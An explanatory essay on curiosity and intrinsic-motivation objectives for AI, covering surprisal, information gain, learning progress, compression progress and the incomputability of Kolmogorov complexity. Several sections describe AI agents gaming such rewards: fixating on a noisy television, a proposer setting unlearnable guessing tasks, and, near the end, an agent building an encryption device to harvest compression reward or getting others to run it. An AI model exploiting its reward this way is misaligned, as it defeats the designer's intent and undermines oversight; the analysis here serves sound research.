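# Learning as an objective to optimise, and feedback from evaluation functions that cannot be computed

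## What it means to make learning an objective

Making learning an objective means building a system whose goal is to acquire knowledge, with no other task. In machine learning, an objective is a quantity that engineers train or build a system to maximise or minimise, such as the number of games a chess program wins or the closeness of a program's translation to a human one. It is less clear that "learn as much as possible" can take the same form. It requires a measure of how much a system has learned, preferably one that gives a higher score for knowing the laws of motion than for knowing the licence plates in a car park. The best-founded candidates come from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs, but no computer can calculate these measures. A system trained toward one of them has to get its feedback from something else, such as an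 approximation, a prediction or a judge.

One recent experiment comes close to the bare instruction. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen copies of an AI coding assistant, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, for thirty hours each on a small simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The instructions included no task or score, though a file describing the assistant's character included the line "You love exploring and learning new things". The underlying model never changed. The agents recorded what they learned in text files, which survived an hourly reset of the island.

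The thirteen histories diverged. Almost all the agents discovered that throwing the rock hard creates new cubes. Six found that a cube thrown mid-jump flies much higher, which the designers had not known their simulator allowed. Agent 12 made pictures out of cubes for twenty-five sessions in a row (an anchor, a butterfly, a sailboat) and never stepped onto a raised platform. Agent 7 wrongly wrote in its notes that placing one cube on another does not work reliably.

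The length of an agent's notes doesn't measure how much it learned, because a false belief adds as much text as a true one. Cloos and colleagues chose four tasks and compared the thirteen experienced agents with thirteen newcomers to the island. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two five-block towers within an hour, compared with two of the newcomers. The experienced agents also put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. The groups scored about the same on the tallest single tower, and two experienced agents did worse than every newcomer. Agent 7 built taller towers after the experimenters erased the false belief from its notes. Comparing the groups this way is a sensible test of whether the agents had learned anything useful, but the results depend on which tasks the experimenters picked. All four reward stacking, lifting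 or throwing, and agent 12 might well have come first on a test of drawing with cubes.

### Learning a task and learning as such

In ordinary machine learning, learning is only a means to performing a task better. *The evaluation function of an AI is not its aim* (Halberstadt, 2021) describes the usual loop: a system performs a task, an evaluation function scores the result, and training adapts the system to score better next time. An evaluation function is a rule that scores what a system has done or learned. Engineers call it a loss function when lower scores are better. For GPT-3, an early large language model, the task was to continue a piece of text, and the loss measured how close its guess came to the actual continuation. The model learns grammar, or the capital of France, because knowing them lowers the loss, so nobody has to evaluate whether they are worth knowing.

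When a system has no set task, someone or something has to decide what it should learn. Reinforcement learning is the field that has worked on this most. In it, a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) leaves the user to define the reward. It quotes the "reward hypothesis", which holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total reward, but notes that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. If the hypothesis is true, it should be possible to express the goal of learning as a reward. Rewards designed for this purpose are called intrinsic rewards, which *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as rewards computed only from what an agent observes during its lifetime, without access to hidden facts about the environment.

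*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 objectives in three families. Curiosity objectives reward prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress. Entropy objectives reward visits to rarely seen situations, and competency objectives reward the ability to bring about reliably different outcomes. Each agent explored under one objective and built a world model, an internal model that predicts the effects of actions, which the researchers then tested on tasks. Curiosity objectives did best overall, but the ranking depended on the setting. When agents controlled simulated bodies and received the joint positions as input, many objectives did as well as training on the task itself. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting played from images, the best objective reached 51% of the task-trained agent's performance, and many of the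 entropy and competency objectives did not help.

Earlier researchers often judged such objectives by how much of an environment the agent visited, or by how quickly it adapted to a new task. Keller and colleagues object that neither measure alone specifies what an agent should learn about its world. They propose that experience is valuable to the extent that it supports a model that can predict the outcomes of actions and guide later behaviour. This is reasonable, but it again makes learning a means to something else, if indirectly, and what the agent should learn still depends on which later tasks the researchers have in mind. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) raises a related worry that the agent still maximises a single reward tied to its current environment, and so may overfit to that environment and learn little that helps in another.

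The alternative is to measure learnable content without reference to any task. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. The paper says explicitly that the measure does not account for whether that structure matters for any particular task. A designer who uses such a score avoids depending on someone's choice of tasks, but learns only how much knowledge was gained, not what it is worth.

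### Three roles of an evaluation function

A system's objective can mean the standard for judging its success, the signal used to train it, or the goal that the trained system itself pursues. When the objective is learning, these three can differ greatly.

An evaluation function used as a standard of success represents what the designer wants. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) writes the designer's true preferences as one reward function, *r*\*, and notes that they are usually too complex to specify exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy, *r̂*, which only approximates them. In this subject, a proxy is a computable score that stands in for an evaluation function nobody can compute or observe. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also distinguishes the designer from the agent, and allows the designer to observe more than the agent does. A standard can define success even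 if nobody can calculate it, as "the true value of everything this system now knows" does, although such a standard is useless for training.

Training needs feedback, the signal that reaches the system and changes it. Feedback has to be a number that is available at a specific time, but it can be less than the full score. A reader replying to Halberstadt pointed out that in many current systems only the gradient of the evaluation function matters, which is the direction in which a small change would improve the score. Adding a million points to every score would not change the training. This gives some hope for functions that nobody can compute, since a signal that ranks nearby alternatives correctly may be enough.

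The last role an objective can have is as the trained system's own aim. Halberstadt argues that a system need not pursue the score used to train it, contrary to the common assumption. He points to evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people who use birth control. He also thinks a vastly stronger GPT-3 would probably not hack the internet to make all text identical and therefore easy to predict. The hack would improve predictions only once it worked very well, so training would have no gradual path toward it. Turner (2022) explains in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A robot rewarded for putting away trash therefore comes to seek out trash, and need not care about the button that delivers the reward. Neither author claims certainty. Turner limits the argument to certain training algorithms and grants that reward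 can become a system's target. The argument is also weaker for language models, because they already have the concept of reward before reinforcement learning starts.

If they are broadly right, a system trained on a score for learning may end up pursuing something that only correlated with the score during training, such as novelty or writing notes. On the island, all three roles were separate. Four tasks defined success after the fact, no signal altered the model, and what the agents pursued presumably came from the model's earlier training and a description of its character.

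### Bits, programs and three strings

The scores with the best claim to measure learning in general measure it in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. It is also the space that one binary digit, a 0 or a 1, takes up in a file. The two meanings agree because an efficient code uses log₂(1/*p*) bits for an event of probability *p*, so a coin flip takes one bit and an event with one chance in eight takes three. Someone who predicts a sequence well can therefore write it down in fewer bits, so learning can be measured by how much it shortens the description.

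The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written K(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *x* and halts. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes it as the length of the ultimately compressed version of a file, a lower limit for every compression method, known or unknown. The paper mainly uses a close variant, written C(*x*). Changing the programming language changes the value by at most a constant that does not depend on *x*.

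Suppose three files each contain a million binary digits. The first alternates 0 and 1, the second records flips of a fair coin, and the third contains the opening digits of pi in binary. A line of code that prints "01" half a million times reproduces the first file, so its Kolmogorov complexity is a few hundred bits at most. Almost certainly, no short program reproduces the coin flips. Finzi and colleagues give the standard bound that a random string has a less than 2⁻ᶜ chance of having a program at least *c* bits shorter than itself, so fewer than one such file in a million can be shortened by even twenty bits. An ordinary file compressor cannot shorten the digits of pi, even though a short program can calculate them. Vitányi notes that researchers who use real compressors to approximate Kolmogorov complexity assume that natural data contain no constructs like pi.

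A two-part code splits a description into a model and the bits needed to specify the data given the model. In symbols, the best such code has length

L(*x*) = min over *H* of [ L(*H*) + log₂(1/P(*x* | *H*)) ],

where L(*H*) is the length of the model *H* and P(*x* | *H*) is the probability that the model gives to the data. A complicated model has to earn its length by making the data cheaper to specify.

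| File of a million binary digits | K(*x*) | Model in the two-part code | Bits left for the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | a few hundred at most | "repeat 01" | almost none |
| Coin flips | about a million | "a fair coin" | about a million |
| Pi | a few thousand at most | a program that computes pi | almost none |

Kolmogorov complexity by itself would make a poor score for learning because it ranks the coin flips highest, even though there is nothing to learn about them except that the coin is fair. The two-part code handles them better because it assigns nearly all their bits to the data and very few to the model. The result for pi depends heavily on which models the learner can consider. A learner that looks only at the frequencies of neighbouring digits will treat the file as coin flips. If it later finds the right program, its description shrinks from a million bits to a few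 thousand. Scores based on compression progress reward this kind of saving.

### What a program can and cannot work out

A function is computable if some program, given any input, halts with the correct output. *On Empirical Entropy* (2011) gives the *n*th prime number as an example. A program that computes it may take very long for a large *n*, but it eventually finishes with the right answer.

Kolmogorov complexity, by contrast, cannot be computed. The obvious method, as Vitányi explains, is to run every program up to roughly the length of *x* and pick the shortest that outputs *x*. But some of those programs never halt, and no general procedure can identify them all, which is known as the halting problem. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes and stop when it finds one. Knowing whether that program stops would settle Goldbach's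 conjecture, which dates from 1742. While a shorter program is still running, we generally can't rule out that it will eventually output *x*. A short proof shows that no other method avoids this problem for all strings.

Some functions that no program can compute can still be approximated from one side, and are called semicomputable. Kolmogorov complexity is one. To estimate it for a string *x*, one can run all the candidate programs for a thousand steps, then for a million, then for longer, and after each round record the length of the shortest that has printed *x*. This estimate never rises, and *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) observes that because it is always a whole number, it reaches the true value after finitely many rounds and stays there. But nothing in the process shows when this has happened. For the file of pi, the estimate might stay near a million for a long time, then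 drop without warning when a program for pi finishes its run. Vitányi adds that for any running time fixed in advance and any margin of error, the estimate is too high by more than that margin for infinitely many strings. No second program can approach the true value from below, because one could then wait for the two bounds to meet, and the function would be computable.

Limit-computability is a weaker grade still. A program's guesses may go up as well as down, as long as they eventually settle on the right value, again with no signal that they have settled. By Shoenfield's limit lemma, which *Kolmogorov Complexity Theory over the Reals* (2008) restates, the limit-computable functions are exactly those a program could compute if it could look up answers to the halting problem. One example, from *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, is a function that records how well the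 best model up to a given size fits a string. No program can approach it steadily from above or from below, but a program given answers to the halting problem could compute it.

The difference between the grades affects whether feedback can be final. When an estimate of K(*x*) falls, someone has found a shorter description, and no later computation can undo that. A trainer may have to withdraw credit if the function is only limit-computable, because later estimates can reverse an earlier improvement.

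### The parts of the problem

To maximise learning, a system needs a way to score it. The usual scores measure surprise, shifts in belief, or bits saved. All of these can be high even when the learning is worthless, so the system also needs a filter that separates structure from noise. But trivial subjects have plenty of structure too, so someone must still decide which truths are worth knowing, a question philosophers of science were debating well before machine learning existed.

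No program can compute the cleanest measures of structure, so it matters how far from computable they are and whether an evaluation that never finishes can still give useful feedback. A designer may instead rely on a prediction of what will prove worth learning, or on the verdict of a human or machine judge. The system will optimise whatever the designer chooses, possibly very hard, and can exploit any gap between the substitute and the intended evaluation.

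## Scoring learning by surprise, information gain and compression

Researchers have tried four main ways to score learning: by how wrong a learner's predictions are, how much its beliefs change, how much its predictions improve, and how many bits it saves in describing what it has seen. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) gives an example that helps to compare them. An agent can open red and blue boxes. Each red box contains a geometric pattern that is new to the agent and easy to learn. Each blue box contains white noise, which nothing can learn to predict. A good score should lead the agent to keep opening new red boxes.

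Suppose each box contains a row of 100 squares, each black or white (the numbers here are invented). A red box shows the same row every time you look, and that row is one of 1,024 regular patterns. A blue box shows a new row each time, with the colour of each square decided by a coin flip.

### Prediction error

The simplest score is the size of the learner's mistake:

*r* = ‖*x̂* − *x*‖,

where *x̂* is the learner's prediction of its next observation, *x* is what it then observes, and the bars stand for the distance between the two. For a learner that gives probabilities, the equivalent is the surprisal, log₂(1/P(*x*)), which is the number of bits an efficient code spends on *x*. An agent that maximises either score goes wherever its model predicts worst. Schmidhuber built such an agent in 1990, and later wrote that the design optimistically assumed that the model would improve wherever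 its error was high.

In the example, the agent at first gets about 50 squares wrong in either box. After, say, ten looks in the red box, it has learned the row and makes no more mistakes there, so its reward for looking there falls to zero. Looking in the blue box will always give a reward of about 50, so the agent keeps looking there.

Prediction error can still work well where little is random. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents never saw the game score. The researchers also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal what the game's designers wanted. In Breakout, for instance, an agent rewarded only for staying alive scores highly.

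Predicting the next screen pixel by pixel worked badly everywhere, so most agents predicted a compact summary of it. One summary came from a neural network with fixed random weights, and another came from a network trained to work out which action the agent had just taken. This training favours the parts of the screen that the agent can influence. Agents using the trained network outscored randomly acting agents in 75% of the Atari games, and agents using the random network did so in 70%.

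Breakout shows how this can happen. The player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and the pattern of bricks gets more complicated as the ball removes them. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent already predicts well. The agent therefore tries to stay alive and collects points along the way. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies became so long that they broke the game emulator.

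Burda and colleagues think curiosity does well partly because designers arrange their games so that a player who makes progress keeps seeing new things. In a few games, such as Ice Hockey, curiosity did worse than random play. The results therefore reflect game design as much as prediction error. Points also measure how well an agent plays, which is only indirect evidence of what it has learned.

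### The noisy-television problem

Burda and colleagues built a nine-room maze to expose the weakness that the blue boxes illustrate, because the games had not exposed it. The maze had a reward in the room farthest from the start. Agents trained only on that reward never found it, while agents with an added curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if they trained for long enough.

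In the noisy-television problem, an agent that maximises surprisal keeps watching a television that shows random images. Its prediction error stays high, but it gains no useful information. Even with a perfect model, the agent's average surprisal at a random event equals the event's entropy, the average number of bits needed to record the outcome, so the agent looks for the most random thing it can find. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classes this as reward hacking, in which a system collects reward without doing what its designer intended.

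A summary that keeps only what the agent can influence leaves out ordinary static. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that this defence fails once the agent has a remote control, because the agent's own actions then cause the noise.

A deterministic process can also keep surprising a learner, as a noisy television does. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes a robot that might keep running fast into a wall because it cannot predict how it will bounce. The laws of mechanics determine the bounce, but to predict it the robot would need to know all the physical properties of its body and of the wall.

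### Information gain

A surprise that leaves a learner's beliefs unchanged has taught it nothing. Information gain therefore measures the change in belief, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old:

*IG* = sum over *H* of P(*H* | *x*) · log₂ [ P(*H* | *x*) / P(*H*) ].

Here P(*H*) is the probability the learner gave to a hypothesis *H* before observing *x*, and P(*H* | *x*) is the probability it gives *H* afterwards. The logarithm is the number of times the probability of *H* has doubled, and is negative if the probability has fallen. The sum is the average of these logarithms, with each hypothesis weighted by its new probability. If no probability changes, the gain is zero, however unlikely *x* was.

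Suppose the agent starts by giving a probability of 1/2 to a box containing noise and divides the other half equally among the 1,024 patterns, so that each gets 1/2,048. One look into a red box makes the right pattern almost certain. Its probability has doubled eleven times, so the gain is 11 bits. One look into a blue box makes noise almost certain, for a gain of 1 bit. A second look into either box gains almost nothing, so the agent does best to move on to another red box.

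Schmidhuber and his co-workers used this score as a reward in 1995, comparing a model's probabilities for the next event before and after each observation. In 2005 Baldi and Itti called it Bayesian surprise and found that it explained some patterns in human visual attention better than certain earlier approaches.

The main difficulty with information gain is that it needs a set of hypotheses with probabilities, and it misses any structure that none of them describes. If the agent's hypotheses did not include the pattern in a red box, the agent would conclude that the box contained noise and gain 1 bit. Schmidhuber's example is pi, whose digits look like coin flips to a simple statistical learner. Planning is also difficult, because the computation needed to find the best plan for gaining information grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead, as Herrmann and Schmidhuber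 (2026) note in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*.

### Learning progress

Most neural networks have no explicit list of hypotheses, but it is easy to measure whether their predictions are getting better. In its simplest form, learning progress is

*LP* = *e*(*x*; θₜ) − *e*(*x*; θₜ₊₁),

where θₜ stands for the learner's adjustable parameters at time *t*, θₜ₊₁ for the same parameters after one more step of training, and *e*(*x*; θ) for the error in predicting *x* with parameters θ. Over ten looks, the agent's errors on the red box fall from 50 to 0, which makes 50 points of progress. On new rows from the blue box they stay around 50, so progress is about zero.

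In 1991, a year after his prediction-error agent, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in the model's predictions. Random input makes a model's errors fluctuate, so one version of the system included a second network that learned to predict how the model would change. When the input was noise, these changes would be small and cancel out over time, so the second network could learn to predict no progress.

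A robot that can do several different things faces another problem. Oudeyer and colleagues noticed that if it simply compares its recent errors with slightly older ones, it can earn reward by switching from a hard activity to an easy one. Its average error falls, though it has not improved at either. Their system, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, compares errors only among similar situations. It stores the robot's experiences and sorts them into regions. When a region contains too many experiences, the system splits it in two, choosing the split that makes the outcomes within each part as uniform as possible. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors, from which the system calculates

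*progress in a region* = *average error a while ago* − *average error now*.

Each average typically covers about 25 predictions, and the two averages are about 15 predictions apart. The robot then chooses the action with the highest expected progress.

Oudeyer and colleagues tested the system on a real robot, which they placed on a baby's play mat with objects it could learn to manipulate. The robot first spent its time on things that were easy to learn, then gradually turned to harder ones, and avoided situations in which it could learn nothing. Nobody had programmed this order. The robot planned only one step ahead, and Schmidhuber objects that such a system will prefer a small reward now to many large ones later. Oudeyer and colleagues had chosen this simplification to make their results easier to interpret.

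The two groups also disagreed about comparing errors just before and just after a single experience. Oudeyer and colleagues argued that chance fluctuations can distort the comparison, and that it fails for learners that memorise an example at once. Schmidhuber replied that his 1991 system was designed to handle such fluctuations.

A recent experiment supports the worry about fluctuations, at least for the simplest version of the score. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) uses a grid of 900 cells, each displaying 200 binary digits. Half the cells never change their digits, and the other half show new random digits at every visit. Agents explored the grid for 35,000 steps under different rewards while training a model to predict the displays. The researchers measured the model's error on the learnable cells, averaged over five runs.

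| Reward for exploring | Final error on learnable cells (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Rarity of visits to a cell | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus true noise | 1.74 |

Agents rewarded for prediction error got stuck among the noisy cells. Agents rewarded for one-step learning progress did far better, but still did worse than agents that moved randomly. Random movement works well in this grid because it has no obstacles and an agent easily wanders into the learnable half. The experiment also left out the second network from Schmidhuber's 1991 system, so it doesn't settle the dispute about that design.

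Bhaskara and Wang's reward is the prediction error minus an estimate of the noise. They start from a broader score, the model's total improvement on everything the agent has visited. Re-testing the model on every past visit after each step would take far too much computation. But if rewards count equally whenever they arrive, the improvements on any one visit add up to a sum like (*e*₁ − *e*₂) + (*e*₂ − *e*₃) + (*e*₃ − *e*₄), where everything cancels except the first and last errors. The reward for a visit can therefore be the model's current error minus the error that will remain at the end of training.

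That final error is unknown during training, so a second network, the critic, estimates it from the errors that remain just after each update. Estimating this error is much easier than learning the displays. After 400 steps the critic's estimate for the noisy cells was within 5% of the true noise level. The older scores are special cases of the same formula. Assuming a final error of zero gives the prediction-error reward, and using the error after a single update gives one-step learning progress. The approach has so far passed a test only in this small grid, though *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) also proposes rewarding a model's improvement as a defence against noise.

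### Compression progress

Learning progress leaves a loophole for memorisation. Suppose the agent stores one row from a blue box and the score then compares its errors on that same row before and after. They fall from 50 to 0, which earns as much as learning a red box, but the stored row won't help with the next look. Schmidhuber's remedy is to count the size of the model as well as its errors. The reward is then

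*r*(*t*+1) = C(*p*(*t*), *h*) − C(*p*(*t*+1), *h*),

where *h* is the history of everything the agent has done and observed up to time *t*+1, *p*(*t*) is its compressor at time *t*, and *p*(*t*+1) is the compressor after further learning. C(*p*, *h*) is the number of bits needed to specify the compressor plus whatever it fails to predict in the history, as in a two-part code. Both compressors have to encode the same history. Otherwise each new observation would lengthen the description and could hide the saving.

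Suppose the agent's code in the example uses 1 bit to record whether a row has a pattern and 10 more to specify which of the 1,024 patterns it is. Before the agent notices the pattern in a red box, it needs that 1 bit plus 1 for each of the 100 squares, or 101 bits. Afterwards it needs 11, so it saves 90. A row from a blue box takes 101 bits both before and after the agent memorises it, because memorising only moves 100 bits from the data to the model.

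| Score (invented numbers) | Red box, while learning | Red box, once learned | Blue box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 50 at the first look | 0 | 50 at every look |
| Information gain | 11 bits | 0 | 1 bit, then 0 |
| Learning progress | 50 | 0 | about 0, or 50 if memorised |
| Compression progress | 90 bits | 0 | 0 |

The red box scores 90 bits of compression progress but only 11 bits of information gain because the two calculations assume different learners. The learner that updates probabilities had already considered all 1,024 patterns before it opened the box. The compressor had to search for the right pattern, and it is rewarded for what it found. Compression progress is therefore better suited to a learner with limited computing power, which can have all the data it needs and still miss the pattern.

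Between 2006 and 2010 Schmidhuber developed the idea into a general theory of curiosity. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes a scientific discovery as an unusually large saving of bits. Newton's law of gravity can be written as a short piece of code, but it greatly shortens the description of many observations of falling apples and other objects. Einstein's general relativity shortens the description further by explaining deviations from Newton's predictions.

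Schmidhuber calls something beautiful to an observer if the observer can describe it in few bits, and interesting while that number is still falling. A dark room quickly becomes boring because the observer can predict it completely, and a screen of white noise is boring because it never gets easier to describe. Similarly, a listener has nothing more to learn from a song they have just heard ten times, and may find one in a completely unfamiliar style too irregular to learn from. By contrast, Friston and colleagues proposed a theory in which agents act to reduce their prediction errors, and critics objected that such an agent ought to go into a dark room and stay there.

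Schmidhuber also applies the theory to painting, jokes and the pleasure of learning to juggle. He acknowledges that the evidence for these applications is mostly anecdotal, and suggests testing them by asking people to rate their enjoyment while their predictions improve. The theory assumes that explaining the past better helps an agent predict the future and solve other problems. He grants that one can always design an environment in which curiosity makes an agent perform worse.

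The full score is hard to use. Testing two compressors on an agent's entire history takes longer as the history grows, and the reward may arrive long after the actions that led to it, so the agent has trouble learning which actions to repeat. For this reason, Schmidhuber's systems of the 1990s used only parts of the history. He also offers a version of C that accounts for computing time by adding the logarithm of the compressor's running time to its length. Halving the running time then lowers C by as much as shortening the compressor by one bit.

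### Scores relative to one learner

None of these four scores requires knowing the Kolmogorov complexity of the data. The shortest possible description sets a lower limit on C, but the reward only compares two compressors that the agent has. A computer can run both on the stored history and count the bits, so the reward is computable, although Schmidhuber notes that the ideal method of choosing actions to maximise it is not.

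The scores are computable because they measure what one particular learner has learned, so they depend on the learner as much as on the world. A learner that never finds a program for generating the digits of pi makes no compression progress on a file of them. People who have studied twelve-tone music tend to enjoy it more than others do because, according to Schmidhuber, they are better able to recognise its structure. In Bhaskara and Wang's method, the estimated noise includes errors that a larger network could eliminate but the current one cannot. They consider this an advantage because it directs a limited network toward what it can learn in practice, but it also means that a low score is not evidence that there is nothing to learn.

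Information gain, learning progress and compression progress all reward the rate of learning rather than how much a learner knows. An agent that already recognises every red pattern encodes each new red box in 11 bits and receives no reward, while a beginner receives 90 bits of reward for the same box. An expert that has run out of new patterns receives the same reward as a beginner watching static. Over a fixed history, the bits saved add up to the length of the agent's first description minus the length of its last, so the total depends on how little the agent knew at the start as well as how much it knows at the end. Rewarding the rate of learning helps keep an agent exploring, but a trainer cannot tell which of two agents knows more by comparing their rewards.

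### Learnability rewards for language models

Progress scores have a newer use in language models that produce their own training material. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe a cycle in which a model learns from data, uses what it has learned to generate new data or tasks, and learns from those. A naive version leads to model collapse, in which training on its own output makes the model worse. The model therefore needs a way to select material it can still learn from. But information gain, learning progress and compression progress all measure learning after it has happened, so finding the best task would mean training on every candidate.

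*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a substitute that takes less computation. One language model plays two roles, a proposer that invents programming tasks and a solver that attempts them. Each task involves a short program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver has to work out one of the three from information about the others. Because the model invents the tasks and running the code checks the answers, people don't have to do either.

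Zhao and colleagues define the proposer's reward as the improvement they expect from training on a task, but they calculate it from the solver's success rate. The solver attempts the task several times, and if *s* is the fraction of attempts that succeed, the reward is

*r* = 0 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1, and *r* = 1 − *s* otherwise.

A task scores zero if the solver always or never gets it right. With eight attempts, a task solved seven times scores 0.125, one solved four times scores 0.5, and one solved once scores 0.875. The formula therefore gives the highest scores to the hardest tasks that the solver sometimes gets right, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours tasks of moderate difficulty.

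Without any human-written tasks, the system raised average scores on mathematics tests by 10.9 points for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 15.2 points for a version specialised in code, even though both had practised only on programming tasks. These gains come from the whole system, including the automatic checking, so they do not show how much the proposer's reward contributed.

The success rate is also a weaker measure of learning than the definition of the reward suggests, because it doesn't compare the solver before and after training. Suppose the proposer writes a program that prints either 0 or 1 after a calculation far too long for the solver to follow. The solver can only guess, so it will be right about half the time. The proposer then receives a reward of about 0.5, the same as for a task that the solver is halfway to mastering, although practising on this program would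 teach the solver nothing.

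## How worthless learning can earn a high score

Unlike a success rate, compression progress gives no reward for a task at which the agent can only guess. But an agent can earn a lot of reward by learning things that nobody would want to know. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, raised this objection with Schmidhuber in 2009.

### The encryption device

At the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, Schmidhuber argued that science, art and humour all come from finding ways to describe things in fewer bits. One of his examples, according to a report The New Atlantis (2009) wrote during the talk, was a caricaturist who could supposedly capture President Obama's face in five lines. The report describes a theory of human intelligence, but Yudkowsky remembers a stronger claim, that increasing the compression of environmental data was the only goal an AI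 would need.

Yudkowsky gave his account in a 2016 talk at Stanford. *AI Alignment*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, is an abridged transcript. In the question session he agreed that science helps to compress observations. But he said an agent could achieve much more compression by building a device that encrypts a stream of digits and then reveals the key.

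Suppose the device takes a row of a million 1s and encrypts it with a random 256-bit key (the numbers are invented). Without the key, the result looks random, so the agent has to store all million bits. The agent built the device and already knows how the cipher works, so when the device displays the key, the agent can describe the whole stream as "a million 1s, encrypted with this key". That description takes a few hundred bits, which saves nearly a million. The device then repeats the process with a new key.

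An agent that can always store an observation verbatim will never save more bits than it takes in. The device lets the agent save almost all of those bits, as fast as it can read them, so it is hard to see how anything could score much higher. Scientific data rarely allow such large savings, because the agent can usually predict part of the data already and another part remains noise.

The defences against noisy televisions don't help here, because the stream does become predictable. In terms of the coloured boxes, the device supplies an endless series of red boxes that look blue until the key arrives. Learning progress also rewards watching the device, if the agent measures its errors on the same stream before and after it gets the key. Information gain is more resistant, because the key is the only thing the agent doesn't know about the device. The agent can therefore gain at most 256 bits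 from each stream, though those bits are just as useless.

A designer might try to exclude data that the agent has produced itself, but that rule would also deny credit to a physicist who makes particles collide to record the debris. The agent could also evade the rule by getting someone else to run the device. And running the device fits curiosity as Schmidhuber defined it in 2008, a desire to "create or discover" data with regularities in them, because the device creates such data.

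Yudkowsky told the story to show how hard it is to foresee what maximises a function. Someone looking for ways to increase compression will think of activities they already value, such as science. These do increase it, but something worthless could increase it more. Early tests may not reveal the problem either, since an agent that can't yet build such a device might well spend its time on something like science.

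### Counting the bits

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) analyses a similar example, which it credits to Steve Rayhawk. The example uses a pseudorandom number generator, a program that stretches a short random string (the seed) into a longer one that looks like coin flips. The agent sees 2ⁿ bits of the generator's output and then the *n*-bit seed.

If *n* is 20, the sequence is about a million bits long, and an agent that cannot find the pattern has to store every bit. Once the agent has the seed, it needs to store only the seed's 20 bits and the generator's code, whose length doesn't depend on *n*. This saves nearly a million bits, and the saving grows with *n*. Yudkowsky's device works in much the same way, because many ciphers combine the message with the output of a pseudorandom generator seeded with the key. Encrypting a row of 0s with such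 a cipher produces exactly the generator's output.

Looks discusses whether the agent needs to store the whole sequence before it sees the seed. If it knows the generator, it could store the first *n* digits or so, with a short program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces those digits, then prints the rest. A few extra digits make a wrong match unlikely. This description is about as long as the one that uses the seed, so if the score counts only length, revealing the seed hardly improves it.

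Schmidhuber's other version of the score adds the logarithm of the running time to the length. Looks calculates that the seed would still be worth very little under this version.

Testing one seed takes roughly *n* steps and there are 2ⁿ seeds, so the charge for the search is

log₂(*n* · 2ⁿ) = *n* + log₂ *n*.

But printing 2ⁿ digits from the seed also takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the description that uses the seed also has a time penalty of about *n*. The stored digits and the seed are about equally long. Revealing the seed therefore saves only about log₂ *n* bits, or about 4 bits when *n* is 20.

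The saving is this small because the sequence is so long compared with the seed. An agent that reads 2ⁿ digits has already taken about 2ⁿ steps, and trying every seed takes only about *n* times as many. With a longer seed and a shorter sequence, the search becomes hopeless. Suppose the seed has a million bits and the sequence two million. The number of possible seeds then has about 301,000 digits, so no computer could try them all. Counting both the stored digits and the charge for time, the search description costs

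*n* + (*n* + log₂ *n*) = 2*n* + log₂ *n*,

or slightly more than two million bits. The agent would do just as well to write out the sequence digit by digit. With the seed it needs only about a million bits, because printing two million digits adds a charge of only about 21. Revealing the seed therefore saves it about a million bits.

| Sequence | Charge for running time | Lowest cost before the seed | Cost with the seed | Saving |
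|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million bits from a 20-bit seed | None | 20 | 20 | almost none |
| A million bits from a 20-bit seed | Logarithmic | 44 | 40 | 4 |
| Two million bits from a million-bit seed | None | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | almost none |
| Two million bits from a million-bit seed | Logarithmic | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

(The table gives costs in bits, leaves out the programs' code and rounds off small terms.)

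Looks concludes that the problem remains for agents with too little computing power to search through the seeds, and that these are the agents compression progress is meant for. When the seed is long, the logarithmic penalty doesn't protect these agents.

The shortest description of the two-million-bit sequence is about a million bits long both before and after the agent sees the seed. Seeing the seed changes only the description that the agent has found. An agent with unlimited computing time, scored on length alone, would gain nothing from the device. A limited agent can collect reward whenever there is a large gap between its own description and the shortest one, and it can use a cipher to create such gaps whenever it likes. Comparing the agent's own descriptions makes the score computable, but it also makes this exploit possible.

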